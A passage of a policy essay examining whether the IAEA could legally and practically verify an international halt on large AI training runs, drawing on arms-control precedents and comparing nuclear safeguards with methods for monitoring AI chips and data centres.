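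AI verification has no similar history. Some data centres will run on nuclear power, but safeguards would apply to the reactors, not the computers. The agency has dealt with computing that might help a state build a bomb. The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, for example, restricted computer models of nuclear explosions, but that precedent would not cover a company training a chatbot.

Helping a laboratory is also much less contentious than inspecting a rival's data centres. A state that does not want a PCR machine can decline it, and other members lose little if the agency interprets its purpose broadly. A halt organization would accuse governments of breaking a treaty. An accused government would look for a legal defence, and it would have an obvious one if the inspectorate were working outside its founding treaty. North Korea disputed the inspectors' rights in 1993 even though the Statute clearly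 covered plutonium.

Members could settle whether the Statute must be amended before inspections began. Under Article XVII, the Board or the General Conference can ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion if the UN General Assembly authorizes the request. The Court has said that an organization may particularly need such advice when interpreting its own constitution. The 1949 opinion took about four months, but the WHO waited almost three years before the Court declined to answer its request. If nobody asks in advance, a member that objects can still take a dispute over the Statute to the Court later, when a halt might already depend on the inspectors.

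### The steps of an amendment

Any member can propose an amendment under Article XVIII. The Director General sends the text to all members at least 90 days before the General Conference considers it, and the Board submits its observations. The Conference must then approve it by two-thirds of the members present and voting. Delegates from over 150 of the 180 members attended the 2025 Conference, according to the IAEA (2025). If 150 members voted, 100 would have to be in favour, though 80 would be enough if 30 of the 150 abstained.

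After the vote, governments have to accept the amendment through their own constitutional procedures, which in many countries involve parliament. Each one then deposits a document recording its acceptance with the United States government, which keeps the records for the Statute. The amendment takes effect when two-thirds of all members have done this. Unlike abstaining in the vote, doing nothing at this stage has the same effect as refusing.

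The IAEA had 180 members in mid-2025, and the Maldives became the 181st on 4 December, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. With 181 members, an amendment needs 121 acceptances to reach the required two-thirds. Jornal Económico's *Timor-Leste adere à Agência de Energia Atómica* (2026) reports that the General Conference approved Timor-Leste as the 182nd member in September 2026. The requirement rises to 122 once Timor-Leste deposits its acceptance of the Statute.

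An amendment that passes this test binds every member, including those that voted against it. A member unwilling to accept it may withdraw from the agency. Supporters of expanding the mandate would have to weigh the risk that a dispute over AI drives out members that the IAEA needs for its nuclear work.

An amendment for AI would also have to change several articles. Article II would need a second purpose and Article III a new function. The inspection rights in Article XII would have to be extended to chips and training runs. Members might want to revisit Article VI too, because it reserves Board seats for the states most advanced in atomic energy, and not all of them are leaders in AI.

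Even an amended Statute would only permit the agency to do the work. The agency would apply these safeguards only when states requested them, so the amendment alone would not oblige any state to open its data centres. The duty to stop large training runs and admit inspectors would have to come from a separate agreement, which would need its own ratifications.

### The amendments so far

Members have amended the Statute three times, according to a note in the IAEA's edition of the text. The amendments took effect on 31 January 1963, 1 June 1973 and 28 December 1989. All three changed Article VI, which covers the composition of the Board. None changed the agency's purpose, its functions or the rights of its inspectors.

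The last of the three amendments raised the number of seats for the most advanced nuclear states from nine to ten. The General Conference approved it in September 1984, a few months after China joined. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to Article VI, paragraph A, sub 1 of the Statute* shows that China and the Soviet Union accepted it within six months, while the United States took four years. Jamaica's acceptance arrived on the day the amendment took effect, more than five years after the vote.

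On 1 October 1999 the Conference approved two more amendments, neither of which is in force 27 years later. One would enlarge the Board from 35 seats to 43, and the other would let the agency adopt a budget every two years instead of every year.

| | Tenth seat for advanced nuclear states | Larger Board | Two-year budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | September 1984 | October 1999 | October 1999 |
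| Acceptances | 75 | 70 | 62 |
| Status | In force since December 1989 | 51 short of 121 | 59 short of 121 |
| China, India, Russia and the United States | All accepted | None has accepted | None has accepted |

The IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) counted 68 acceptances of the larger Board. Niger followed in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute*. Half of the 70 acceptances came in the first five years and the rest over the next 22.

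Part of the delay comes from disagreement over which region each state belongs to. Members fill most Board seats by region, and the enlargement cannot take effect until they agree on this. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Advocates for Sovereign Equality of IAEA Member States* (2023) reports that 17 members were outside the regional groups. Existing Board members also have little reason to hurry, since a larger Board would dilute their votes.

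The budget amendment is more revealing because hardly anyone has a reason to oppose it. In a published decision, the IAEA's General Conference described two-year budgets as nearly universal among UN organizations. The IAEA's *Amendement de l'article XIV.A du Statut* (2025) says that preparing a budget every year uses considerable resources when money is short. Yet no state accepted the amendment in the year before that report, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article XIV, paragraph A, of the Statute* still shows 62 parties. Governments rarely consider a change in another organization's accounting urgent enough to put before their parliaments, and Article XVIII sets no deadline.

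The number of acceptances required has also risen, because more than 25 states have joined since October 1999 and every three new members raise it by two. In 1989 about 75 acceptances were enough, so the larger Board would be close to taking effect if the agency still had as many members as it did then.

An AI amendment would probably not meet the same indifference. If the leading powers wanted a halt, they would press other governments to ratify, and fear of advanced AI is a much stronger motive than better accounting. The 1984 amendment shows that Washington, Moscow and Beijing can all accept a change to the Statute, but it added only one seat and still took five years with their support. An AI amendment would add a second subject to the agency's work, and some members would oppose it.

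Iran has already used Article II to complain about the agency's priorities. In July 2026 its mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) criticized a "hyperfocus on safeguards" that, in its view, absorbs most of the regular budget and leaves technical help for developing countries dependent on voluntary money. A new inspectorate for data centres would strengthen that complaint. The General Conference has difficulty agreeing even on familiar subjects. According to a statement by Russia's mission in Vienna, reported by RIA Novosti, the conference failed in September 2026 to agree on any of its five customary resolutions, which cover matters such as safeguards, nuclear safety and technical cooperation.

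### Would a separate treaty avoid the problem?

States might try to avoid amending the Statute by naming the IAEA as the inspectorate of a separate AI treaty, as the NPT does for nuclear material. They would then ask the Board to agree, rather than wait for 121 governments to accept an amendment.

A treaty of this kind would allow inspectors to enter a data centre, because each party would have consented, but whether the IAEA may send them depends on its Statute. The agency would not be a party to the treaty, so the treaty could not oblige it to take the job. The Board would have to accept on its behalf, and Article VI gives the Board authority only to carry out the agency's functions in accordance with the Statute. Article III.D also requires the agency's agreements with states to conform to the Statute, so the Board cannot give the agency a new function by signing an agreement to perform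 it.

The separate treaty therefore still depends on what "any bilateral or multilateral arrangement" means in Article III.A.5. The case for a broad reading would be somewhat stronger than before, because there would be a clear request and written consent from every state under inspection. The NPT does little to support the broad reading, because its inspections also fit the narrow one.

Funding could lead to a dispute over this. Under Article XIV, all members share the cost of safeguards that the agency applies to bilateral or multilateral arrangements, minus whatever it can recover from the parties. A member that had stayed out of the AI treaty could object that it was paying for work outside the Statute. The parties could resolve that complaint by covering the whole cost themselves, but members could still object that the Director General, the inspectors and the Board were spending their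 time on something other than atomic energy.

If nearly every IAEA member joined the AI treaty and none objected, the legal doubt might fade, as it did with nuclear security, because the members would in effect have agreed on what their Statute means. But with that much support, an amendment could probably pass too, and supporters could start both procedures at the same time. The parties would need another inspectorate while they waited for the 121st acceptance.

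The agency could take on smaller tasks with much less legal risk. Its Director General could keep the ratifications of an AI treaty, as he does for the nuclear safety convention, though any government could do that too. Article XVI lets the Board, with the General Conference's approval, make agreements with organizations whose work is "related" to the IAEA's. Under such an agreement, the IAEA could advise a new halt organization on seals, record-keeping and training inspectors. "Related" is a looser test than "in the field of atomic energy", and the new organization would carry out the inspections under its own treaty.

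The founders of a new organization could also choose how many countries, and which ones, had to ratify its treaty before it took effect. The IAEA's founders required 18 ratifications, including at least three from Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. They opened the Statute for signature on 26 October 1956, and it took effect nine months later.

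## Who was given the inspections under earlier arms treaties?

Governments have chosen between the IAEA and a new inspectorate several times. They gave the IAEA the inspections under the NPT and for the nuclear part of Iraq's disarmament. They founded new bodies for chemical weapons, for Iraq's other weapons and for the ban on nuclear tests. The test ban is the most useful precedent, because negotiators debated a detailed proposal to use the IAEA and rejected it, even though the subject was nuclear.

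### The nuclear test ban, 1994–96

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids every nuclear explosion, whatever its purpose. Diplomats negotiated it in the Conference on Disarmament, a forum in Geneva that then had 37 members and worked by consensus. Instruments around the world do most of the compliance checking by recording tremors in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and traces of radioactivity. Inspectors would visit a site only if there was reason to suspect a test.

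In December 1993, Sweden proposed that the IAEA verify a comprehensive nuclear test ban. Under the Swedish draft, reprinted in *Implementing the Comprehensive Test Ban* (Arnett 1994), the agency would coordinate the monitoring and ask governments to explain suspicious events. If doubts remained, any party could request an inspection. The IAEA's Board would decide on the request by a two-thirds majority of those voting, and would report violations to the Security Council. Sweden's 1983 draft had left most of the work to national authorities, and its 1991 draft would have founded a new organization.

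The conference invited the IAEA to comment, and in February 1994 Mohamed ElBaradei, later its Director General, presented the agency's paper. The IAEA already had a building, a staff and laboratories that could analyse samples. It also measured airborne radioactivity and had sent inspection teams of up to 30 people to Iraq. Adding the test ban to its work would probably cost less than founding a new organization. Governments then expected a bill of about $100 million in the first year and $60–80 million in each later year.

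Critics replied that the IAEA knew little about seismology, which is central to test-ban monitoring because a state that wants to hide a test will probably conduct it underground. The agency had used seismology only on a small scale, for example to find safe sites for nuclear plants around the Mediterranean. Even the savings were uncertain, because the IAEA had little office space to spare and the reports of seismic activity alone would run to about 100 pages a day.

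Other objections concerned the agency's reputation. Arnett lists its task of promoting nuclear power, the secrecy around safeguards, its role in the NPT, and disagreement over its part in the crises in Iraq and North Korea. The NPT role was a problem because India, Israel and Pakistan had refused to join that treaty, and the negotiators wanted all three in the test ban. In a chapter of Arnett's volume, Patricia Lewis adds that some members of the IAEA's Board might stay out of the test ban, while most of the states that joined would have no seat on the Board. Lewis thought verifying the test ban fitted the agency's statutory objectives, so the legal position was less of a problem than it would be for AI.

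To get around these objections, Australia proposed in March 1994 a small separate organization in Vienna, near the IAEA, that could pay the agency for technical and administrative services. By July, Australia's proposal was gaining support as Sweden's lost it. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), a report on the talks, found that only Brazil and Egypt still supported Sweden's proposal in October 1995. The remaining supporters cited cost and convenience among their reasons, but accepted that the agency would need extra money.

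Some governments still wanted a close connection between the new organization and the IAEA. The draft text in the Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995) puts disputed passages in square brackets. In one, the new organization's executive council would supervise a formal agreement with the IAEA. In another, council members who also sat on the IAEA's Board would serve the same terms on both. According to ACRONYM, one proposal would have filled the council from the Board, which suited many Western countries because it favoured states with large nuclear industries. Opponents said it put "the foxes in charge of the henhouse", discriminated against developing countries and discouraged states from giving up nuclear power.

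The negotiators settled on a new body in Vienna, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO). The final treaty ties it only loosely to the IAEA. Article II calls the CTBTO "an independent body" that shall "seek to utilize existing expertise and facilities, as appropriate" through arrangements with other international organizations, and names only the IAEA as an example. The CTBTO's conference, in which every party has a vote, must approve any such arrangement unless it is a minor commercial contract. The CTBTO can therefore get help from the IAEA, but the IAEA's Board has no authority over the CTBTO's inspections or judgments.

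A new organization also let the parties design their own council. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson, 2009) describes a long argument over its 51 seats. The five NPT nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan all wanted permanent seats on the council, which might one day judge them. None got one, but regional quotas, technical criteria and rotation ensured that no state could be permanently excluded. The United States wanted inspections to be easier to start than China did. They agreed to require 30 of the 51 votes to approve one, after China said it could not sign a treaty that required only a simple majority.

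The monitoring has worked well. When North Korea tested a small device in October 2006, the network was only about 60% complete, but 20 stations detected the explosion, according to a comment by the CTBTO's head, Tibor Tóth, in Johnson's book. The CTBTO also helped the IAEA after the Fukushima accident in 2011 by giving it measurements of radioactivity in the air.

On-site inspections have been tried only in exercises, because the treaty is not in force. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and the United States and China are among those that have not ratified it, so choosing the right inspectorate was not enough to persuade the major powers to accept inspection. A Preparatory Commission still governed the organization in November 2025 (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Australian National Statement to the 65th Preparatory Commission Meeting*, 2025).

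### The NPT and its European rival

When the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the NPT in the 1960s, the IAEA was already inspecting nuclear exports to make sure that buyers used them peacefully. Lewis notes in Arnett's volume that the NPT's safeguards were almost the same as those the agency had applied to such exports for a decade. The treaty therefore did not need a new organization to carry out its inspections.

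The IAEA's serious rival was Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose inspectors checked civilian nuclear material in West Germany, Italy and other member states. These countries wanted to keep their own system and worried that outside inspectors would learn commercial secrets. The Soviet Union objected that Western allies would be inspecting themselves. The dispute left the draft treaty's article on safeguards blank until January 1968. Under the compromise, the treaty names the IAEA as the inspectorate but lets states make agreements with it as a group. Euratom kept its inspectors, and the IAEA checks their findings and takes its own measurements.

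States with growing nuclear industries also won limits on the inspectors. In 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to every IAEA member, to work out the standard safeguards agreement for the NPT. There, West Germany and Japan pressed for routine inspections to be limited to certain points in a declared plant. Those limits made the IAEA acceptable but also made it easier to run a secret programme, as Iraq did before 1991.

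The Board's membership was no better suited to the NPT than it would have been to the test ban. India has never joined the NPT but regularly sits on the Board, where it voted in 2005 to find Iran in non-compliance with its NPT safeguards agreement. The NPT's parties have tolerated this mismatch for more than fifty years.

### Chemical weapons and private industry

The negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in 1993, had no suitable existing inspectorate. The IAEA had no expertise in chemical plants. The treaty against biological weapons had no inspectors, and Wasil and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it.

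Negotiators therefore argued about how much international inspection to accept. The United States proposed inspections at short notice in 1984. The Soviet Union accepted the principle in 1987, and American officials then began to worry about their own secrets. The negotiations led to the OPCW, whose inspectors watched governments destroy their declared weapons until the last American stocks were gone in 2023. OPCW inspectors also visit private companies that have never made a weapon. A halt organization would spend much of its time inspecting companies too, since they own most large data centres.

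Industrial sites far outnumber military ones. Before the convention took effect, experts expected 43 weapons factories and 33 storage sites, according to figures in Arnett's volume. They also expected more than 300 plants handling "Schedule 2" chemicals, 400 handling "Schedule 3" chemicals and over 5,000 other chemical plants. The schedules rank chemicals by how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Schedule 1 includes sarin, a nerve agent with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 includes ingredients of such agents that have some civilian uses, and Schedule 3 includes phosgene, which manufacturers use in bulk to make plastics.

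Companies report to their own government, which sends declarations to the OPCW. The rules for inspections depend on the risk:

- **Schedule 2 plants** get 48 hours' notice, and inspectors may stay for up to 96 hours.
- **Schedule 3 plants and other chemical plants** get five days' notice, and inspectors may stay for 24 hours. No country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year, however many plants it has.

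A cap like this would be risky under an AI halt. Inspectors can leave some ordinary chemical plants unchecked because most are poorly suited to making weapons. But any large cluster of AI chips could run a prohibited training job, so a country with hundreds of data centres could hide one at a site that inspectors had no visits left to check.

The OPCW's way of protecting trade secrets is more promising. Inspectors can analyse a sample at the plant with software that compares it only with a library of relevant chemicals. They learn whether a listed substance is present, but not what else the company makes. But American law forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country and lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds. If the United States claimed a right to refuse inspections under an AI halt, China would surely claim it too, and each could keep inspectors out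 of the data centres that the other most wanted to see.

Chemical companies helped make inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention work. Their trade associations advised the negotiators, and several firms opened their plants for trial inspections. They wanted to distance themselves from chemical weapons, and they stood to lose exports if their countries stayed out, because the convention restricts trade with non-members. The convention also interfered little with their normal business. A halt would stop the leading AI companies from developing their most valuable product, so they would have much less reason to cooperate.

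Routine industrial inspections have caused few serious disputes, and the OPCW carried out about 240 a year before the pandemic. Its strongest power is the "challenge inspection", which any member can demand anywhere on another member's territory and which goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote to stop it. No member had demanded one by 2025, even against Syria, although OPCW investigators concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons after the country joined the convention. The members instead suspended some of Syria's rights in 2021. Governments may be just as reluctant to demand a search of a rival's data centre, whichever organization would carry it out.

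### Iraq in 1991

After the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. Resolution 687 of April 1991 put the IAEA's Director General in charge of the nuclear part and a new UN Special Commission, known as UNSCOM, in charge of the rest. No international body had inspectors for the other weapons, because the chemical treaty was unfinished and no treaty covered missiles.

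The IAEA was given the nuclear inspections even though it had just failed to detect Iraq's nuclear programme. Some American officials reportedly wanted UNSCOM to take over the nuclear work too. But the IAEA had laboratories and experienced nuclear inspectors, and its first team reached Iraq within six weeks of the resolution.

But the Council did not rely on the agency's ordinary procedures. UNSCOM could choose undeclared sites for the IAEA to inspect, and it provided aircraft and intelligence from governments. The IAEA set up a special Action Team outside its Department of Safeguards, and the team's reports went to the Security Council, so the Board had little part in the work. The two organizations argued over who was in charge and how to handle intelligence, but within months their inspectors had uncovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium.

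Much of this success depended on Iraq's defeat. Iraq was under heavy sanctions, and the ceasefire terms gave it no right to refuse inspectors. The United States and China would join an AI halt only voluntarily, so neither would agree to such sweeping powers unless it trusted the people who held them.

UNSCOM later lost that kind of trust. Governments lent it most of its experts and paid them, and in early 1999 newspapers reported that American intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq. The Security Council replaced it that December with a commission whose inspectors were UN employees. The IAEA remained responsible for nuclear inspections. MIRI's plan could lose trust in the same way, because American and Chinese intelligence services would do part of the verification.

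### Two treaties without a chosen inspectorate

Governments have discussed a ban on producing fissile material for weapons since the 1990s but have never seriously negotiated one. The ban would cover plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which IAEA inspectors already measure. In 1993 the UN General Assembly asked the agency to help study how to verify a ban. A draft treaty by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, would have the agency do the inspections. The United States proposed a text in 2006 with no international inspectorate, because the Bush administration doubted that anyone could verify a ban effectively. The disagreement has been much more about whether to have inspections than about who should do them.

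The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, requires a nuclear-armed state that joins to let a "competent international authority" verify the end of its weapons programme. The treaty does not name this authority but allows the parties to designate one or more. They had designated none by their third meeting in March 2025. The IAEA has relevant experience, since it checked the dismantling of South Africa's programme in the 1990s.

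The delay has done them little harm, because no nuclear-armed state has joined and there is nothing yet to verify. The parties to an AI halt could not wait, because before stopping its own training runs, each leading power would want to know who would inspect its rival.

### What explains the choices?

The cases suggest using an existing body when it already has the right skills, its members are roughly the states that will join the new treaty, and those states trust its board.

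| Case | Skills in an existing body? | Matching members? | Trusted board? | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | Yes, the IAEA | Mostly | Enough, once states had limited inspectors' access | IAEA |
| Iraq, nuclear | Yes, the IAEA | Did not matter, as the Security Council gave the orders | In doubt, so the Council took charge | IAEA, with help from UNSCOM |
| Iraq, other weapons | No | No candidate | No candidate | New commission |
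| Chemical weapons | No | No candidate | No candidate | New organization |
| Test ban | Partly, the IAEA | Partly | Not by enough states | New organization |
| Fissile material | Yes, the IAEA | Mostly | Not yet tested | None yet |

Existing skills explain most of the decisions. States gave the work to the IAEA when it was already doing something very similar, and founded a new body when no organization was. The match between an organization's members and a treaty's parties explains much less, because critics of a role for the IAEA in the test ban complained of a mismatch that the NPT's parties had accepted for decades.

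Skills alone do not easily explain why the CTBTO, rather than the IAEA, was given the test ban inspections. The IAEA lacked seismologists, but it could have hired them, as the CTBTO had to. Distrust of the agency and its link with the NPT probably explain the choice. Yet three years earlier, when confidence in the IAEA was very low, the Security Council had still given it the nuclear work in Iraq. The Council could do this because it supervised the work itself. Distrust of the Board therefore seems to rule out the IAEA only when the Board would be in charge.

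Habit may also have mattered. Arnett's volume points out that the delegations negotiating the test ban were the same ones that had just created the OPCW, and that Australia's draft copied many of its rules. A new organization was a familiar solution to them, which it had not been to negotiators in 1968. There are too few cases to tell how much this mattered. Cost did not decide the matter, since the test ban's negotiators rejected the option expected to be cheaper.

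### Which case is most like AI?

Supporters of a halt tend to cite the nuclear and chemical precedents together. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) draws on both the IAEA and the OPCW in proposing a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips, a global register of compute, and controls on production and exports. Citing both makes sense for the design of inspections, but they are opposite precedents for whether to use an existing body, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave inspections to the IAEA, which already existed, while the Chemical Weapons Convention created the OPCW.

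In terms of existing inspection skills, an AI treaty is closer to the chemical weapons treaty than to the NPT, because no international organization inspects data centres. The IAEA's experience with declarations, seals and cameras would help, but the agency has less of the technical knowledge it would need than it had for the test ban, when it could at least measure radioactivity and analyse samples.

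Membership would be only a modest obstacle to giving AI verification to the IAEA. The United States and China both belong to the agency and sit on its Board. The most important non-member is Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. The IAEA has nonetheless applied safeguards there for decades under a special arrangement involving the United States. A new organization would need a similar arrangement, because Beijing would oppose Taiwan joining any organization of states.

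Trust is a bigger problem. China is unlikely to want the IAEA's Board to judge its data centres after losing the Board's vote on Iran in September 2026. China also insisted that a test-ban inspection require 30 votes out of 51, which shows how much it cares about the rules for starting one. The United States would probably be just as careful if inspectors were coming to its own companies. The parties could keep the IAEA's inspectors and put a different council in charge, as in Iraq, but those inspectors would still have to learn about computing.

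These precedents therefore favour a new organization that can buy services from the IAEA, much as Australia proposed for the test ban. But the CTBTO had an advantage that a halt organization would lack, because scientists had been testing a worldwide seismic network while diplomats negotiated the treaty. By August 1995, ACRONYM reports, 37 primary and 75 auxiliary stations were taking part, with a data centre in Virginia. Nothing on that scale exists for monitoring AI data centres, so a halt organization would have to develop many of its methods after states had begun to depend on them.

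## Which IAEA inspection methods would work on computing?

Most of the IAEA's methods would work on AI chips as physical objects. Inspectors could count, seal and film chips much as they do nuclear fuel. Checking what the chips compute is much harder, because a chip in its declared place can still be training a prohibited model.

Two studies compare the methods in detail. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI counterparts to 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a country's nuclear programme. Krawec takes no side on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, adapted the IAEA's test of correctness and completeness to large data centres. For correctness, inspectors check that each declared job ran as the developer described it and obeyed the rules. For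 completeness, they check that declared data centres did no undeclared work and that nobody has hidden a large cluster elsewhere. A cheat has to defeat only one of these four checks, so the system is about as strong as the weakest of them.

### Counting chips

Material accounting is a kind of stocktaking. The operator of a nuclear plant regularly measures all the nuclear material in each area and sends the IAEA a list of the type, quantity, form and location of every item. Inspectors take the previous stock, add recorded arrivals, subtract recorded departures and compare the result with the current stock. They also measure a sample of items themselves. If material is missing from the count, they have to decide whether it was mismeasured or diverted.

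Krawec's counterpart is a hardware inventory report. A data centre would confidentially report its chips, memory, storage, networking and cooling equipment to the inspectorate. MIRI's draft treaty, set out in full in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), has a stricter version. Countries would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, giving the chips' location, type, number and, where available, serial numbers. They would update the register at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and destroy old ones only under supervision.

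Krawec rates the feasibility of inventory reports as low because they need a central body that can compel companies to file them. A halt would have to create such a body anyway, so the low rating reflects present institutions more than the method.

Baker and colleagues explain that chips are the best thing to count because data and algorithms take up very little space, and electricity and water have many other uses. Advanced AI chips are specialized, and large numbers of them fill large buildings. They are also easier to count than some nuclear material. In a reprocessing plant, plutonium moves through pipes and tanks in solution, so inspectors can only estimate how much there is. Japan designed its Rokkasho plant to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1% error there would amount to 80 kg, enough for ten bombs by the IAEA's reckoning. Chips are separate items with serial numbers,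 so a count should be exact.

But even if all of a country's chips are in their declared places, some of them may be running a prohibited job, whereas plutonium in its declared place is not in a bomb. So inspectors also need a record of what the chips have been doing. Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors would not need this record if a treaty only capped the computing power that a country could own, because they would only have to make sure that there were no hidden clusters. An AI halt that keeps existing AI services running needs both the count of chips and the record of their use.

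### How quickly would inspectors have to notice?

The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as a "significant quantity", meaning enough that it cannot rule out someone making a bomb. Its deadline for detecting a loss of that size is one month for separated plutonium and three months for plutonium in spent fuel, because a state would first have to extract it.

Under MIRI's draft, the equivalent of 8 kg would be 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft bans training runs above that size, and monitoring would begin at 10²² FLOP.

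If a developer runs H100s at 40% of their top speed of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Sixteen chips would need about 160 million seconds, or five years, to complete a run of 10²⁴ operations. With 10,000 chips, the same run would take 250,000 seconds, or about three days.

| H100 chips | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | How easily could others find them? (Scher and colleagues) |
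|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years | Very hard to find, but exempt from registration |
| 100 | 3 days | 9–10 months | Quite difficult below this number |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | Unclear |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 100,000 | 4 minutes | 7 hours | Easy |

Scher and colleagues estimate that the sixteen chips would take two years rather than five. They assume that the developer achieves 50% of the top speed and uses a more compact number format, which doubles the top speed. Their assumptions would make all the times in the table 60% shorter.

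The IAEA's one-month deadline would be too long for a large data centre. If inspectors came once a month, anyone with more than about 1,000 unwatched chips could finish a prohibited run between visits. MIRI's draft therefore requires continuous monitoring of declared clusters.

Small measurement errors would matter too. If inspectors could measure chip use only to within 1%, the operator of a data centre with 100,000 chips could hide a prohibited run on the equivalent of 1,000 chips every month. This is the Rokkasho problem again, except that the uncertainty is about how the operator uses the chips rather than how many there are.

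MIRI's limits are also lower than the scale that Baker and colleagues studied, thousands of chips working for several months. Even 2,000 chips working for two months would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the level at which MIRI's ban begins. Baker and colleagues think some of their methods might detect smaller jobs, but they warn that sensors could miss them. A halt with a higher threshold would be easier to verify but would also allow more dangerous training.

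### Design checks, seals and cameras

Before a nuclear facility opens, inspectors compare its declared design with the building. They look for ways to remove material unseen and decide where to put cameras and instruments. They return during the facility's life to check for changes.

Inspectors could use a data centre's design to work out how many chips it can power and cool. An H100 chip draws up to 700 watts, so a hall that can supply its chips with one megawatt can run at most about 1,400 of them at full power. The design would also show how the chips connect to one another. Chips have to exchange much more data during training than when they run a finished model. Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could therefore leave a data centre able to run existing models but not to train new ones.

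Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, is more doubtful about limits on connections, because researchers have learned to spread training over many sites with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Technicians can also replace cables much faster than engineers can rebuild a reactor, so inspectors would have to check the connections often.

Inspectors might also need to check the design of the chips, in case a manufacturer had built in a hidden function. They could scan a chip and compare it with the design the manufacturer disclosed, but Baker and colleagues list this comparison among the problems that still need research.

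A seal shows whether anyone has opened a container, and a camera shows whether anyone has come near it. Neither can stop a determined state, but both make it hard to cheat without leaving evidence. Ansari thinks hardware for monitoring AI should meet the same standard. A government with a specialized laboratory could probably defeat the protection on a single chip, but could hardly do this by hand to thousands.

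The IAEA's method of using seals and cameras transfers best to chips that operators have had to switch off because nobody could verify their use. This equipment could help confirm that the chips stayed off.

Chips in use are harder to monitor. A camera can show that nobody has touched a rack of chips, but the operator can give the rack a new task remotely. Working chips also need frequent repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, many due to faulty chips or memory. Technicians would have to break the seals on such a cluster far more often than on stored spent fuel, and record every replacement in the chip register.

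### How could inspectors find undeclared sites?

Of the IAEA's methods, environmental sampling transfers worst to computing. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for tiny particles of uranium and plutonium. The particles can reveal how far someone enriched the uranium, even years after the equipment is gone. Computing leaves no such residue, so once the operator has erased the files, a cluster that trained a prohibited model looks like any other.

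Ansari identifies power monitoring as the closest equivalent. Large training runs draw a lot of electricity at a steady rate, and infrared sensors can detect the heat they produce. But these signs last only as long as the run does, and a climate simulation can produce similar ones. Ansari found no published study of how often the method would raise a false alarm.

Smaller runs would be easy to miss. According to figures Ansari cites, training the language model BLOOM took 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP and about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. That amount of computation is more than half of MIRI's limit, but the average power was only 150 kilowatts, which would not look unusual for a large supermarket.

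The IAEA uses satellite images to look for new construction and signs of activity at nuclear sites. Images of a data centre would show its cooling equipment and power supply, but not what its chips were doing. Baker and colleagues treat images as a supplement to other methods, because a state could build underground, under water or inside another kind of facility. Hiding a data centre would still cost more than building one openly, and would involve more people who might reveal it. Satellites would not help at the bottom of MIRI's range, because 16 H100s fit into two servers.

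Inspectors need to reach a suspected site before the evidence disappears. The Additional Protocol's usual 24 hours' notice would be too long to catch a training run in progress, because the operator could stop it and erase the files within minutes. The chips would take longer to remove. MIRI's draft makes use of this by treating any undeclared cluster above the limit as a violation, so inspectors would not have to prove what it had been computing. The draft also suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any declared cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

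Krawec explains that IAEA analysts evaluate each state every year by comparing the state's reports, inspectors' findings, and other material such as news and trade data. To go undetected, a false declaration therefore has to agree with everything else the analysts know. They follow public sources through a database that collects news, scientific articles, company announcements and social media posts twice a day. Software labels each item and estimates its relevance, and an analyst then confirms or discards it.

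Krawec rates a public database of this kind for AI as highly feasible, because independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies. It could cover new models, research papers, patents and chip shipments. Krawec gives voluntary reporting a medium rating. Some states tell the IAEA more than they have to, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, and AI companies already publish documents on new models' abilities and risks. But under a halt, a company with something to hide would have little reason to volunteer information.

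State-wide analysis should transfer well, because it depends on comparing sources rather than detecting radiation. Some of the best information may come from people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification. They note that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

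These three layers need no new hardware, so they could start soonest. Their weakness is that a small, loyal team may keep its work secret. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 credits 287 contributors, but a training run just above MIRI's limit would need far fewer people, and AI systems can now do part of the work.

### How ready is the technology for checking what chips do?

The other three layers are technical. Security features in the chips could record each job and sign the record with a key that the owner cannot read or change. Network taps could copy a random sample of the data passing between chips to check that it fits the declared job. Sensors could measure the chips' power use to check whether the declared jobs account for all the work the chips did.

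Power readings alone would not show that a declared training run really took place as described. For this, inspectors could repeat parts of it:

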